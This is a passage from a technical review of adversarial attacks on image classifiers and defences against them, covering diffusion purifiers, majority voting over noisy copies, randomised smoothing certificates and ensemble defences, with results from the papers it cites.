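where T(x) is the target. A small change in x therefore passes through as (1 − 2η)I + 2ηJ, where J is the derivative of the target. If the attacker's code keeps the stop-gradient, J disappears and only a multiple of the identity is left. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack becomes identity BPDA. In TARO-2-AA the loss is linear in x once the target is constant, so its second derivative is exactly zero. PyTorch's create_graph option cannot restore a dependence that the stop-gradient has removed. The large drop for TARO-2 suggests that its full-loop attack avoided this problem, but an outside evaluator should check the gradients of both versions against small real changes to the input.

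The developers also tried the low-frequency attack from Kassis and colleagues, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and uses a measure of visual similarity instead of a pixel budget. Averaged over three trials of 64 images each, the attack reduced a DiffPure-style purifier to 0.0%, but left AAOpt with 85.41% and TARO-2-AA with 90.10%. Perturbations computed on the DiffPure-style purifier did even less damage to TARO-2-AA, leaving 94.7%. These results are encouraging for the learned perturbation model, but they provide little evidence about TARO's two noise levels because the test did not include plain TARO-2.

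An outside team would need to fix the settings before attacking, because a real operator does not know which attack is coming. The published tests varied the settings by attack. TARO-2 started from a higher noise level against BPDA than against PGD, and TARO-2-AA changed both its step size and its noise schedule. The consistency penalty also needs a full-loop test, because its improvement from 69.33% to 89.05% at g = 1.5 was measured with the one-step gradient.

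For AAOpt and TARO-2-AA, the most useful new attack would search for perturbations that fool the classifier but to which q assigns low probability, because the cleaner would be less likely to remove them. The evaluator should start some runs from perturbations that already work under the Euclidean budget, clipped to 8/255, and use several hundred steps on at least 512 images.

TARO-2 takes a lot of computation. The PGD tests averaged each prediction over 20 cleaned copies, with 20 cleaning steps per copy, so each one takes 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 runs of the denoiser. The paper's timing of 1.38 seconds for 128 images is for only five cleaning steps, while most of its CIFAR-10 tests used 20.

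## Voting over many cleaned copies of one input

TARO's 20 cleaned copies of an image differ because the purifier draws new random noise on every run, so the classifier may label one copy of an attacked photograph "cat" and the next "dog". Each attacked image therefore has a probability, p, of being misclassified after cleaning, and a single test run shows only whether it was misclassified that time.

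### What one run leaves out

Suppose p is 0.3. An attacker who submits the same image ten times gets at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If the operator instead cleans eleven copies and takes a majority vote, the attacker needs at least six failures at once, which happens about 8% of the time. At p = 0.6, however, the vote fails about 75% of the time, more often than a single copy would. Larger votes exaggerate the difference. With 101 copies, the vote almost never fails at p = 0.3 and fails about 98% of the time at p = 0.6. A vote therefore helps only on images where the attacker can't push p past one half. (These figures assume that all failed copies get the same wrong label. If they split between several, the vote does better.)

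Two defences with the same accuracy in a single-run test can behave very differently:

| Defence | Accuracy on one run | Images that survive ten submissions | Accuracy with a vote of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image fails 30% of the time | 70% | 3% | 92% |
| 30% of images always fail, the rest never | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Chance also affects the attack, since AutoAttack accepts an adversarial example after a single wrong answer, which may be a fluke. Liu and colleagues changed it to check each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. With this change, DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, and that of a similar purifier with a smaller network fell from 57.81% to 46.88%. Kassis and colleagues compared their own 30.86% with the 56.25%, which they treated as the result of a harsher test in which all 20 copies had to be right. If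 Liu and colleagues described their test accurately, part of that gap comes from the difference between the tests rather than from better gradients.

### DiffHammer: attack the draws that fail together

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging gradients over random draws, as EOT does, can steer an attack away from the change that would fool the most draws. EOT assumes that one perturbation can fool most draws. Suppose instead that raising a certain pixel's value would fool six of ten cleaned copies, and lowering it would fool the other four. If the six gradients are +2 and the four are −4, the average is −0.4, so the attack lowers the value and fools only four copies, although raising it would have fooled six.

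DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of draws that share a weakness, and then ignores the rest. Each attack step works as follows:

1. Clean the current image ten times and record the classifier's loss and its gradient at each cleaned copy.
2. Estimate which single change would fool the most copies, and give each copy a weight according to how likely that change is to fool it.
3. Average the gradients using these weights.
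4. Send the average back through one representative cleaning run to obtain a gradient for the input.

The last step saves a lot of time because the attacker backpropagates through one long cleaning process instead of ten, but it slightly weakens the attack. Leaving out the purifier's gradient altogether weakens the attack far more, and raised DiffPure's average accuracy under attack by 27 points.

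The ten copies also serve as a test of the previous step's perturbation. Wang and colleagues report two figures for each defence: the average share of copies that the classifier gets right, and the share of images for which it gets all ten right. The second figure is relevant when one success is enough, for example when someone is trying to log in. They attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, using a WideResNet-70-16 classifier:

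| Purifier | Copies right, no attack | All ten right, no attack | Copies right, PGD | All ten right, PGD | Copies right, DiffHammer | All ten right, DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.98% | 76.56% | 52.73% | 31.05% | 42.54% | 22.66% |
| GDMP | 93.26% | 83.79% | 49.41% | 36.91% | 41.64% | 27.54% |
| Likelihood maximisation | 87.77% | 74.61% | 17.99% | 9.38% | 16.15% | 8.01% |

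Even without an attack, the classifier mislabels at least one of ten copies cleaned by DiffPure for nearly a quarter of images. Someone who keeps resubmitting an ordinary photograph will therefore often get a wrong answer eventually. Under attack, between a third and almost half of the images, depending on the purifier, failed on some draws but not on others, so the result of a single run on those images depended on chance.

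Kassis and colleagues swap the two PGD figures, 31.05% and 36.91%. This makes PGD with full gradients look weaker than BPDA against DiffPure, which would be a sign of a broken attack. In the original results PGD was stronger, leaving 31.05% compared with 36.72% for BPDA. The coding error that Kassis and colleagues found in DiffHammer's gradients is a separate problem.

Wang and colleagues also put the three purifiers in front of two adversarially trained classifiers, which had 60.0% and 53.1% robust accuracy on their own. Under the strongest attack on each combination, the average share of correct copies never exceeded the classifier's own accuracy, and the share of images with all ten copies right was 12 to 25 points lower. Adding one of these purifiers to an already robust classifier and classifying a single copy therefore probably reduces robustness, especially if attackers can try again.

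### How much a majority vote recovers

Limiting the number of submissions would help, but Kassis and colleagues point out that many systems can't. A spam or phishing filter has no account to lock, so an attacker can resend the same message indefinitely. Kassis and colleagues propose a majority vote instead, which they tested with AutoAttack and corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images. The attack ran for up to 100 steps and stopped as soon as it succeeded. In the fourth column, the attack succeeded if one copy was misclassified, and in the last column it had to change the vote.

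| Purifier | Copies | Clean accuracy of the vote | Robust accuracy, all copies right | Robust accuracy, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 89.06% | 35.16% | 35.16% |
| DiffPure | 10 | 91.02% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | 128 | 92.19% | 17.58% | 47.72% |
| GDMP | 1 | 91.80% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| GDMP | 10 | 92.19% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | 128 | 92.19% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

The vote improves both clean and robust accuracy, which is unusual for a change to a purifier. The attack on 128 copies averaged its gradients over 128 noise draws, compared with ten in the other rows, so the gain is not due to a weaker attack. Even against the largest vote, the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

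Part of the gain from voting comes from reducing the attacker's lucky wins, which are rarer with ten copies and rarer still with 128. With one copy, DiffPure's 35.16% is well below the 48.05% that Kassis and colleagues measured when they tested only the final image, because here the attacker got a new random draw at every step and needed only one to be misclassified.

On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, voting over eight copies gave 29.7% to 32.8% robust accuracy across three combinations of purifier and classifier. The classifier labeled all eight copies correctly for only 12.1% to 21.1% of images.

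DiffHammer's selective attack had mixed results in the same tests. With corrected gradients, all ten DiffPure copies were classified correctly for 10.16% of images under DiffHammer, compared with 17.19% under plain AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but a gap of 18 images out of 256 is rather large for that. Against majority voting, the two attacks were nearly equal on DiffPure, and DiffHammer was almost nine points weaker on GDMP. This makes sense if the largest group of draws with a shared weakness often contains fewer than half of all draws. Fooling that group is enough when one wrong copy counts as a failure, but not when the attack must change a majority vote. Evaluators should therefore choose an attack that suits the decision rule.

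Cleaning time grows more slowly than the number of copies, because a graphics processor can clean many small images in parallel. On an A100, cleaning one CIFAR-10 copy took 5.29 seconds, ten took 6.54 and 128 took 26.53. For larger ImageNet images, the time rose from about 7 seconds for one copy to about 25 for eight.

### Smooth changes that survive the noise

Kassis and colleagues then looked for perturbations that would fool most draws at once. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, which produces fine, grainy patterns. Their low-frequency attack instead makes neighbouring pixels change together:

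1. Add a direct change to the image.
2. Pass the result through a chain of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Every pixel has its own weights, and neighbours of a very different colour count for less, which keeps edges sharp.
3. Clean several copies of the filtered image and classify them.
4. Adjust both the direct change and the filter weights to lower the correct class's lead over the others, with a penalty if the image looks too different from the original.

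The penalty uses LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that compares the features a neural network computes from two images. The attack minimises

lead of the correct class + c · max(LPIPS distance − 0.05, 0),

where c is a large constant, and discards any image whose distance is above 0.05. There is no limit on how far an individual pixel value may move.

A simplified denoiser shows why smooth changes get through. An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns. If the strength of one pattern varies across ordinary images with standard deviation s, and the added noise has standard deviation n, the best linear denoiser keeps a fraction s² / (s² + n²) of that pattern. At DiffPure's usual setting, n is about 0.34 relative to the image at its original contrast, so the denoiser keeps 97% of a coarse pattern with s = 2 but only 8% of a fine one with s = 0.1. It scales the perturbation down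 by the same fraction as the image, so it keeps nearly all of a smooth change and removes most of a grainy one.

A diffusion model has the same problem, even though it isn't linear. Ordinary photographs consist mostly of broad variations in brightness and colour, so a purifier that removed them would destroy the picture. The noise also hides these variations poorly, whichever random sample of it the defence draws. A smooth perturbation is therefore more likely to fool most of the copies, which it must do to change the result of the vote.

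With 128 copies voting on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, the attack left almost nothing:

| Dataset | Classifier | Robust accuracy, DiffPure | Robust accuracy, GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2.73% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 3.13% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 0.00% | 0.39% |

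Adversarial training didn't help either. DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had 0.78% robust accuracy. (TARO-2-AA did far better against this attack, but only in its own developers' tests.)

The drop from 47.72% to 3.13% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 has two causes that the experiment doesn't separate. The low-frequency attack makes smoother changes, and it can also make larger ones than 8/255 allows. Running it under both limits would show how much smoothness contributes by itself. The threshold of 0.05 comes from earlier work on removing watermarks from images, and Kassis and colleagues did not run a new study with human viewers. But a real attacker has no reason to stay within 8/255, so an operator worried about any inconspicuous change should take the lower figure seriously. Another attack, StAdv, which shifts pixels instead of recolouring them, also defeated the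 vote but visibly distorted ImageNet pictures.

### Cleaning or randomness?

If DiffPure worked mainly because its noise hides the perturbation, as Nie and colleagues argue, it shouldn't matter much whether an attacker knows which noise the defence will draw, because the restored image would be clean in either case. Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using a purifier of the DiffPure type that adds random noise both before and during denoising. They used 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, and told the attacker some or all of the random numbers in advance:

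| What the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither set of random numbers | 47.27% |
| The noise added before denoising | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The undefended classifier had 0% robust accuracy, so all 47 points came from the purifier. About 30 of them depended on the attacker not knowing the random draws, and at most 17 came from removing the perturbation. A DDIM version of the purifier, which adds no noise during denoising, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the noise added at the start.

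*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the randomness of these purifiers has raised concerns about gradient masking, in which a defence hides its weakness from attackers without removing it. Liu and colleagues respond with a second experiment, in which the defence could use only 128 fixed sets of random numbers and the attacker knew all of them. A single-step perturbation computed from the average gradient over the 128 sets raised the loss much less than one aimed at a single known set. An attacker who knows all the possible draws may therefore still fail if no single perturbation works well against all of them.

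This is decent evidence that randomness makes the attack harder, but it doesn't show how hard. The test used one-step perturbations on 128 images. Kassis and colleagues used many more steps and found perturbations within the usual budget that made the vote wrong on more than half of their images.

Liu and colleagues distinguish one random copy from an average over many. Once the defence has drawn its noise, it is a deterministic network for that run, and a small change to the image can raise its loss sharply. The average over many draws can be much smoother, because the sharp rises occur in different directions for different draws. A defence that classifies one copy doesn't benefit from that smoothness when it predicts, so it relies on the attacker guessing the noise wrong. A large vote does benefit, because it uses the smoother average as the classifier.

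An operator should also avoid reusing a fixed random seed, which developers often do to make results reproducible. An attacker who learns the seed is in the situation shown in the last row of the table.

Giving the attacker the random draws is also a good way to test whether a new purifier removes more of the attack. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their diffusion models on adversarial perturbations, much as ADBM does, and robust accuracy rose whether or not the attacker knew the draws. In the ordinary test, with 200 attack steps, DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 48.93% to 55.76%. Adding more randomness, through an extra random correction at each denoising step, raised it from 55.96% to 59.77% under a shorter attack, but clean accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%.

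### From a vote to a proof

If every copy starts with the same kind of Gaussian noise, a large vote has a property that no attack experiment can establish: a mathematical lower bound on its robustness. The method is called randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g as the one that returns the label a base classifier f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the image x:

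g(x) = the label c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable.

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every image within Euclidean distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

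The proof is easiest with two classes. A perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy images by its length, ‖d‖, without changing the cloud's shape. Nobody knows where the base classifier makes its mistakes, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement consistent with p_A. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, with all the mistakes on the far side. The probability of the original label then falls to

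Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the top class's probability from 90% to 75% at worst. At length 0.64 the probability can fall to 50%, so the guarantee ends there. The result is also tight, since for any longer perturbation, the vote would change for some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B.

The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so f may be random or contain a purifier. A large enough vote over DiffPure's output therefore has a guarantee of this kind, because DiffPure adds Gaussian noise once at the start and doesn't use the original input after that. Its usual noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. GDMP doesn't qualify, because its guidance uses the noise-free input at every step. The basic form of SSNI doesn't qualify either, because its noise level depends on the input and the proof needs a fixed σ.

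The operator can't compute p_A exactly and has to estimate it by classifying many noisy copies. Even if every copy gets the right label, a small sample leaves room for doubt. The table shows the most that can be certified with 99.9% confidence when σ is 0.25:

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 128 | 0.947 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
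| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

A vote over ten copies can be useful in practice even though it proves almost nothing. The operator can certify a test set in advance with many copies and use fewer for daily predictions, but the smaller vote will sometimes differ from the ideal one. If 75% of noisy copies are classified correctly, as in the example above, a vote over eleven copies gives the wrong answer about 3% of the time.

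### Denoising with a ready-made diffusion model

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, so p_A is low and the guarantee is weak. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. In 2020 Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which adds the noise, removes it with a separate denoiser and passes the result to an existing classifier. With denoisers trained for this purpose, the method certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

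Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a public diffusion model and changed almost nothing else. For each noisy copy, the method:

1. finds the diffusion step at which (1 − a)/a equals σ², with σ measured on the model's pixel scale;
2. multiplies the noisy image by √a, so that it has the contrast the model expects;
3. runs the model once and takes its guess at the clean image;
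4. classifies the guess.

They repeated this 10,000 times for each ImageNet image and 100,000 times for each CIFAR-10 image. The figures below are certified accuracies on ImageNet, meaning the share of images that the method classifies correctly with a proven radius of at least the stated value.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
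| Best classifier trained for smoothing, before 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The ready-made components are far ahead at small radii but well behind at radius 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers clean accuracy from 82.8% with σ = 0.25 to 60.0% with σ = 1. On CIFAR-10, after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, Carlini and colleagues reached certified accuracies of 79.3% at radius 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0.

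Part of the improvement comes from stronger classifiers trained on more data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 certified 55.7% at radius 0.5, and 63.8% after fine-tuning, close to the larger model's 65.5%. Extra data therefore isn't essential if the classifier can adapt to the denoiser's output. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also finds that training the classifier to cope with the denoiser's distortions improves the certificates significantly.

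Running the diffusion model once per copy worked better than the usual sequence of random denoising steps. The long sequence produced sharper images, but it invented details that sometimes belonged to another class. In DiffPure, the fresh noise at each step makes a single run harder to attack. It doesn't help a certificate, because the proof already assumes the worst perturbation, and any extra errors lower p_A. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, did better than running the model once. With σ = 1, it raised the CIFAR-10 WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 network runs per copy instead of one.

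Newer work keeps the basic method but tries to reduce its computation or make it more flexible. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level by image and still uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times faster certification. It replaces much of the sampling with calculations on a locally linear approximation of the network, so anyone who adopts it should check that the guarantee holds for the network itself.

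### What the guarantee is worth

The certified radii are small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about a third of a level per colour value. An attacker who uses all of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 makes a change with a Euclidean length of about 6.1, twelve times that radius. To certify a CIFAR-10 image against a full 8/255 perturbation (length 1.7) with σ = 0.5, the classifier would have to be right on about 99.97% of noisy copies.

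Certification also takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues could process 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, so 100,000 copies of one picture took about two minutes. *LipNeXt* (2026), which seeks guarantees that need no sampling, says that up to one certificate in a thousand may be false, a rate it describes as too high for security-critical systems. An operator can lower this error rate only by classifying more copies.

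Kassis and colleagues leave certified defences out of their tests because, they argue, certification takes too much computation to be practical and people may fail to notice changes well outside the certified radius. Their low-frequency attack supports the second objection. It does not limit the Euclidean size of its changes, so a certificate at radius 0.5 gives no assurance against it.

Even so, a modest guarantee has one advantage over any measured robust accuracy, because a better attack can't break it. Attacks with better gradients lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points, with no change to the defence. The 49% that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet in 2019 still holds, apart from the small statistical error, and better methods have since certified higher accuracy.

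Within the small budget, the guarantee also lowers accuracy by less than one might expect. Under the DiffHammer attack, with CIFAR-10 perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, DiffPure still classified 74.49% of copies correctly, though a stronger attack could lower that. Carlini and colleagues proved 65.5% accuracy at the same length for a close relative of DiffPure. An operator who faces only perturbations that small would give up about nine points for a figure that no future attack can reduce.

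## Combining different cleaners or models

Copies of an image cleaned by a single purifier share that purifier's weaknesses, and so do the successive estimates that EGC-FL fuses. The members of an ensemble of different purifiers or classifiers might have different weaknesses. Even if each member is easy to fool alone, an attack on a given image can overturn a majority vote only if a single perturbation within the budget fools at least half of the members.

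Papers on ensembles often show only that a perturbation computed for one member usually fails on the others. This is a weaker result than robustness to an adaptive attacker, who would search for a perturbation that fools several members at once.

### When one perturbation fools two members

In this example, an ensemble has two linear classifiers that take the same two pixels as input, and each outputs "cat" when its margin is positive. The attacker changes the two pixels by a and b. The last two columns show the budget the attacker must exceed under the maximum norm.

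| Margin of member 1 | Margin of member 2 | To fool either one | To fool both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 + 2a | 0.04 + 2b | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 + a + b | 0.04 + a − b | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 + 2a | 0.04 − 2a | 0.02 | Impossible |

With a maximum-norm limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can fool any of these members alone. The members in the top row use different pixels and look independent, but the limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can lower both pixels and fool both members.

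In the middle row, the two members respond to b in opposite directions. Fooling both requires a + b < −0.04 and a − b < −0.04. Adding these inequalities gives a < −0.04, a larger change than the limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows. In the bottom row, any change that pushes one member toward the wrong answer pushes the other toward the right one. But ordinary images also differ in this pixel, and a brighter pixel makes the first member more confident in "cat" and the second more confident in "dog", so two good classifiers for the same task can't be opposed everywhere.

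There is a general rule for linear members with margins m₁ and m₂ and weights w₁ and w₂. No perturbation within ε fools both exactly when some λ between 0 and 1 satisfies

λm₁ + (1 − λ)m₂ ≥ ε · ‖λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. In other words, the pair is safe only if some weighted average of the two members is already robust. Deep networks aren't linear, but within a small budget the rule is a reasonable first guess.

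### Weak defences in combination

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, compared the change needed to fool a whole ensemble with the change needed to fool its parts. They took 100 test images from each dataset, kept the ones that the classifier got right, and searched for the smallest Euclidean change that worked. They attacked three defences:

- Feature squeezing classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed by a median filter. It rejects the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much.
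- Specialists+1 combines one classifier for all ten digits with 20 that each know only some of them.
- The third ensemble rejects an image if any of three separately published detectors flags it.

The table gives the average Euclidean change needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
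| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The ensembles make attacks harder, but the changes an attacker needs to make remain small, and most of the benefit can come from one component. On MNIST, reducing the colours to black and white raised the required change to 3.86 on its own, while a median filter made little difference.

On CIFAR-10, the search for adversarial images against colour reduction alone must have missed smaller changes. It found a change of 0.945, compared with 0.601 for the complete defence. An adversarial image passes the complete defence only if the model gives similar probabilities for its original, smoothed and reduced-colour versions, so it nearly always fools the model after colour reduction alone too. He and colleagues' attack on the complete defence took its gradients from the original and smoothed versions, and used the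 reduced-colour version only to check the result.

The three detectors also overlapped. One was trained on images, one was trained on the classifier's inner layers, and the third measured how unusual the final features were. Perturbations computed to evade either of the first two also evaded the third more than 90% of the time, so it added little. Only about a fifth of the perturbations computed to evade the third detector transferred to the others. A builder should therefore test transfer in both directions before counting a new detector as an independent safeguard.

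### Seventy-two transformations

*ATHENA* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on images altered by a different transformation, and combines their predictions by a vote or an average. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) examined a version with 72 transformations. They separated the 14 reversible ones (shifts, flips and rotations) from the 58 irreversible ones, such as blurring, compression and added noise.

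A network trained and tested on mirrored digits has practically the same task as one that uses the originals, so the two differ little more than two training runs on the same data would. On MNIST, PGD perturbations computed for one ensemble member that used a reversible transformation, such as mirroring, fooled another such member 59.71% of the time on average.

Liao and colleagues designed two attacks on the reversible ensemble. One attacks only the member whose perturbations transfer best, which was the one trained on digits shifted to the top left. This reduced the accuracy of a majority vote from 99.70% to 16.74%. The other works as follows:

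1. Compute a perturbation for every member that still gives the right answer.
2. Undo each member's transformation, so that all the perturbations apply to the original image.
3. Add a weighted average of them to the image, giving more weight to members whose perturbations transfer well.
4. Repeat until every member is wrong or the total change reaches a limit.

This left 16.65% accuracy, with changes about half as large as in the first attack.

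The irreversible members seemed to do better, but they faced an easier test. The team couldn't map their perturbations back to the original image, so it used PGD perturbations computed on a classifier outside the ensemble. Majority-vote accuracy on MNIST was:

| Members | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 14 reversible | 33.24% |
| 14 reversible and 56 irreversible | 45.08% |
| 14 irreversible | 50.81% |
| 56 irreversible | 48.92% |

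Quadrupling the number of irreversible members did not help. Even the 50% is only an upper bound, because the evaluation did not use BPDA, which provides gradients for irreversible transformations. On Fashion-MNIST, the same transferred attack reduced all of these voting ensembles to between 9% and 13% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, put the ensemble inside a single classifier. Their defence has three parts.

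The method first makes four versions of a CIFAR image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. It adds random noise to each, shifts it by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and enlarges it again. The network receives all four versions together, as one image with 12 colour channels instead of three.

The defence also takes a prediction from each of many layers, using a small linear classifier trained on that layer's activity. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final prediction, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted the original class. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly fooled layers in the same part of the network. These experiments do not show whether a single perturbation can fool all the layers.

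A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class from every layer's score for that class. The result for a class is the median over the members or, when the members are layers, typically the third-highest score. This prevents one extreme prediction from deciding the result, as a small example with a median shows:

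| | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtraction | Dog, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer 3, fooled | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Combined | Mean 2 | Mean 4 | Median 0 | Median −1 |

The mean gives "dog" and CrossMax gives "cat". The second subtraction changes nothing here because the highest score for each class is already zero. But CrossMax also hides information from a gradient attack. Near this point, the result depends only on the difference between layer 2's scores for "cat" and "dog", so the gradient contains no information about layers 1 and 3. After the next attack step, a different layer may determine the result.

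Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence using the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with perturbations of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution network alone had 41.44% robust accuracy, and adding the layer predictions raised this to 53.12%. Combining three such networks, without adversarial training, gave 71.88%, close to the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained model they listed. On CIFAR-100, the three networks reached 48.16%, above the listed record of 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the three-network results to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100.

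The perturbations also looked meaningful. Starting from a plain grey image and following the gradient towards "apple" produced a recognisable apple, whereas doing the same with an ordinary classifier produces something like static. With a large budget, an attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

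### The re-evaluation and its correction

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Jie Zhang, Christian Schlarmann and colleagues found severe gradient masking in the defense. The spiky loss surface became much smoother when they fixed the random numbers, so the randomness caused most of the spikes. CrossMax also contributed to the masking.

They also tested whether the original attack was strong enough, using a check any evaluator can copy. They retrained the last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, then ran the attack. It found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to measure the defence's robustness.

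The team trained its own models with the official code and strengthened its attack in stages. The most useful change was to replace CrossMax with a plain mean while computing perturbations, then test those perturbations on the real defence. This is a transfer attack that uses a simplified copy of the defence as the surrogate. The figures are robust accuracies at 8/255, averaged over ten runs on 100 images.

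| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation, in late 2024, reported robust accuracy near zero, but its attack had exceeded the allowed perturbation budget. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reproduced the error and measured a change of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255.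 Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and rewrote the attack. It now saves its final images, and a separate program checks them against the originals and the unmodified defence. Every attack should work this way, because although attack errors usually make a defence look stronger, a bug that enlarges the budget makes it look weaker.

Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of its network. The table covers a smaller model, so this result doesn't contradict it. No outside group has yet tested the combinations of three networks or the adversarially trained versions, because neither the models nor their training code is public.

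Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count because they change what people see. At a lecture, the audience saw attacked images of a house and the sea, chose from a short list of labels, and mostly agreed with the model's wrong answers, "road" and "mountain". Two selected images with limited choices are weak evidence, though small blurry pictures may well be ambiguous. The argument also can't explain most of the ensemble's failures. At the same budget, the adversarially trained record holder classified 42.67% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 13.6% for the ensemble. The images the record holder got right presumably still showed the right object.

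Robust models often have interpretable gradients, but so do some models that aren't robust. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020, produced interpretable perturbations but had little robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also got recognisable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers with no special defence, by building perturbations as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, with random noise and shifts. The pictures therefore came at least partly from the search method, which favours large, smooth shapes. Such a search may never come near the most damaging small change within the budget.

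### Purifiers with shared weaknesses

Transfer attacks that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026 suggest that switching between purifiers at random would achieve little. Random switching relies on the purifiers having different weaknesses, so that an attacker doesn't know which to exploit. The attacks were built on a surrogate, a fast diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps. The surrogate and the eight purifiers under attack all fed the same ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. The attack used 40 PGD steps, averaged over five random draws, at a budget of 4/255.

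The average success rate was 80.4%. That average includes the classifier with no purifier at all, but it is still 79.5% for the eight purifiers alone:

| Purifier | Type | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
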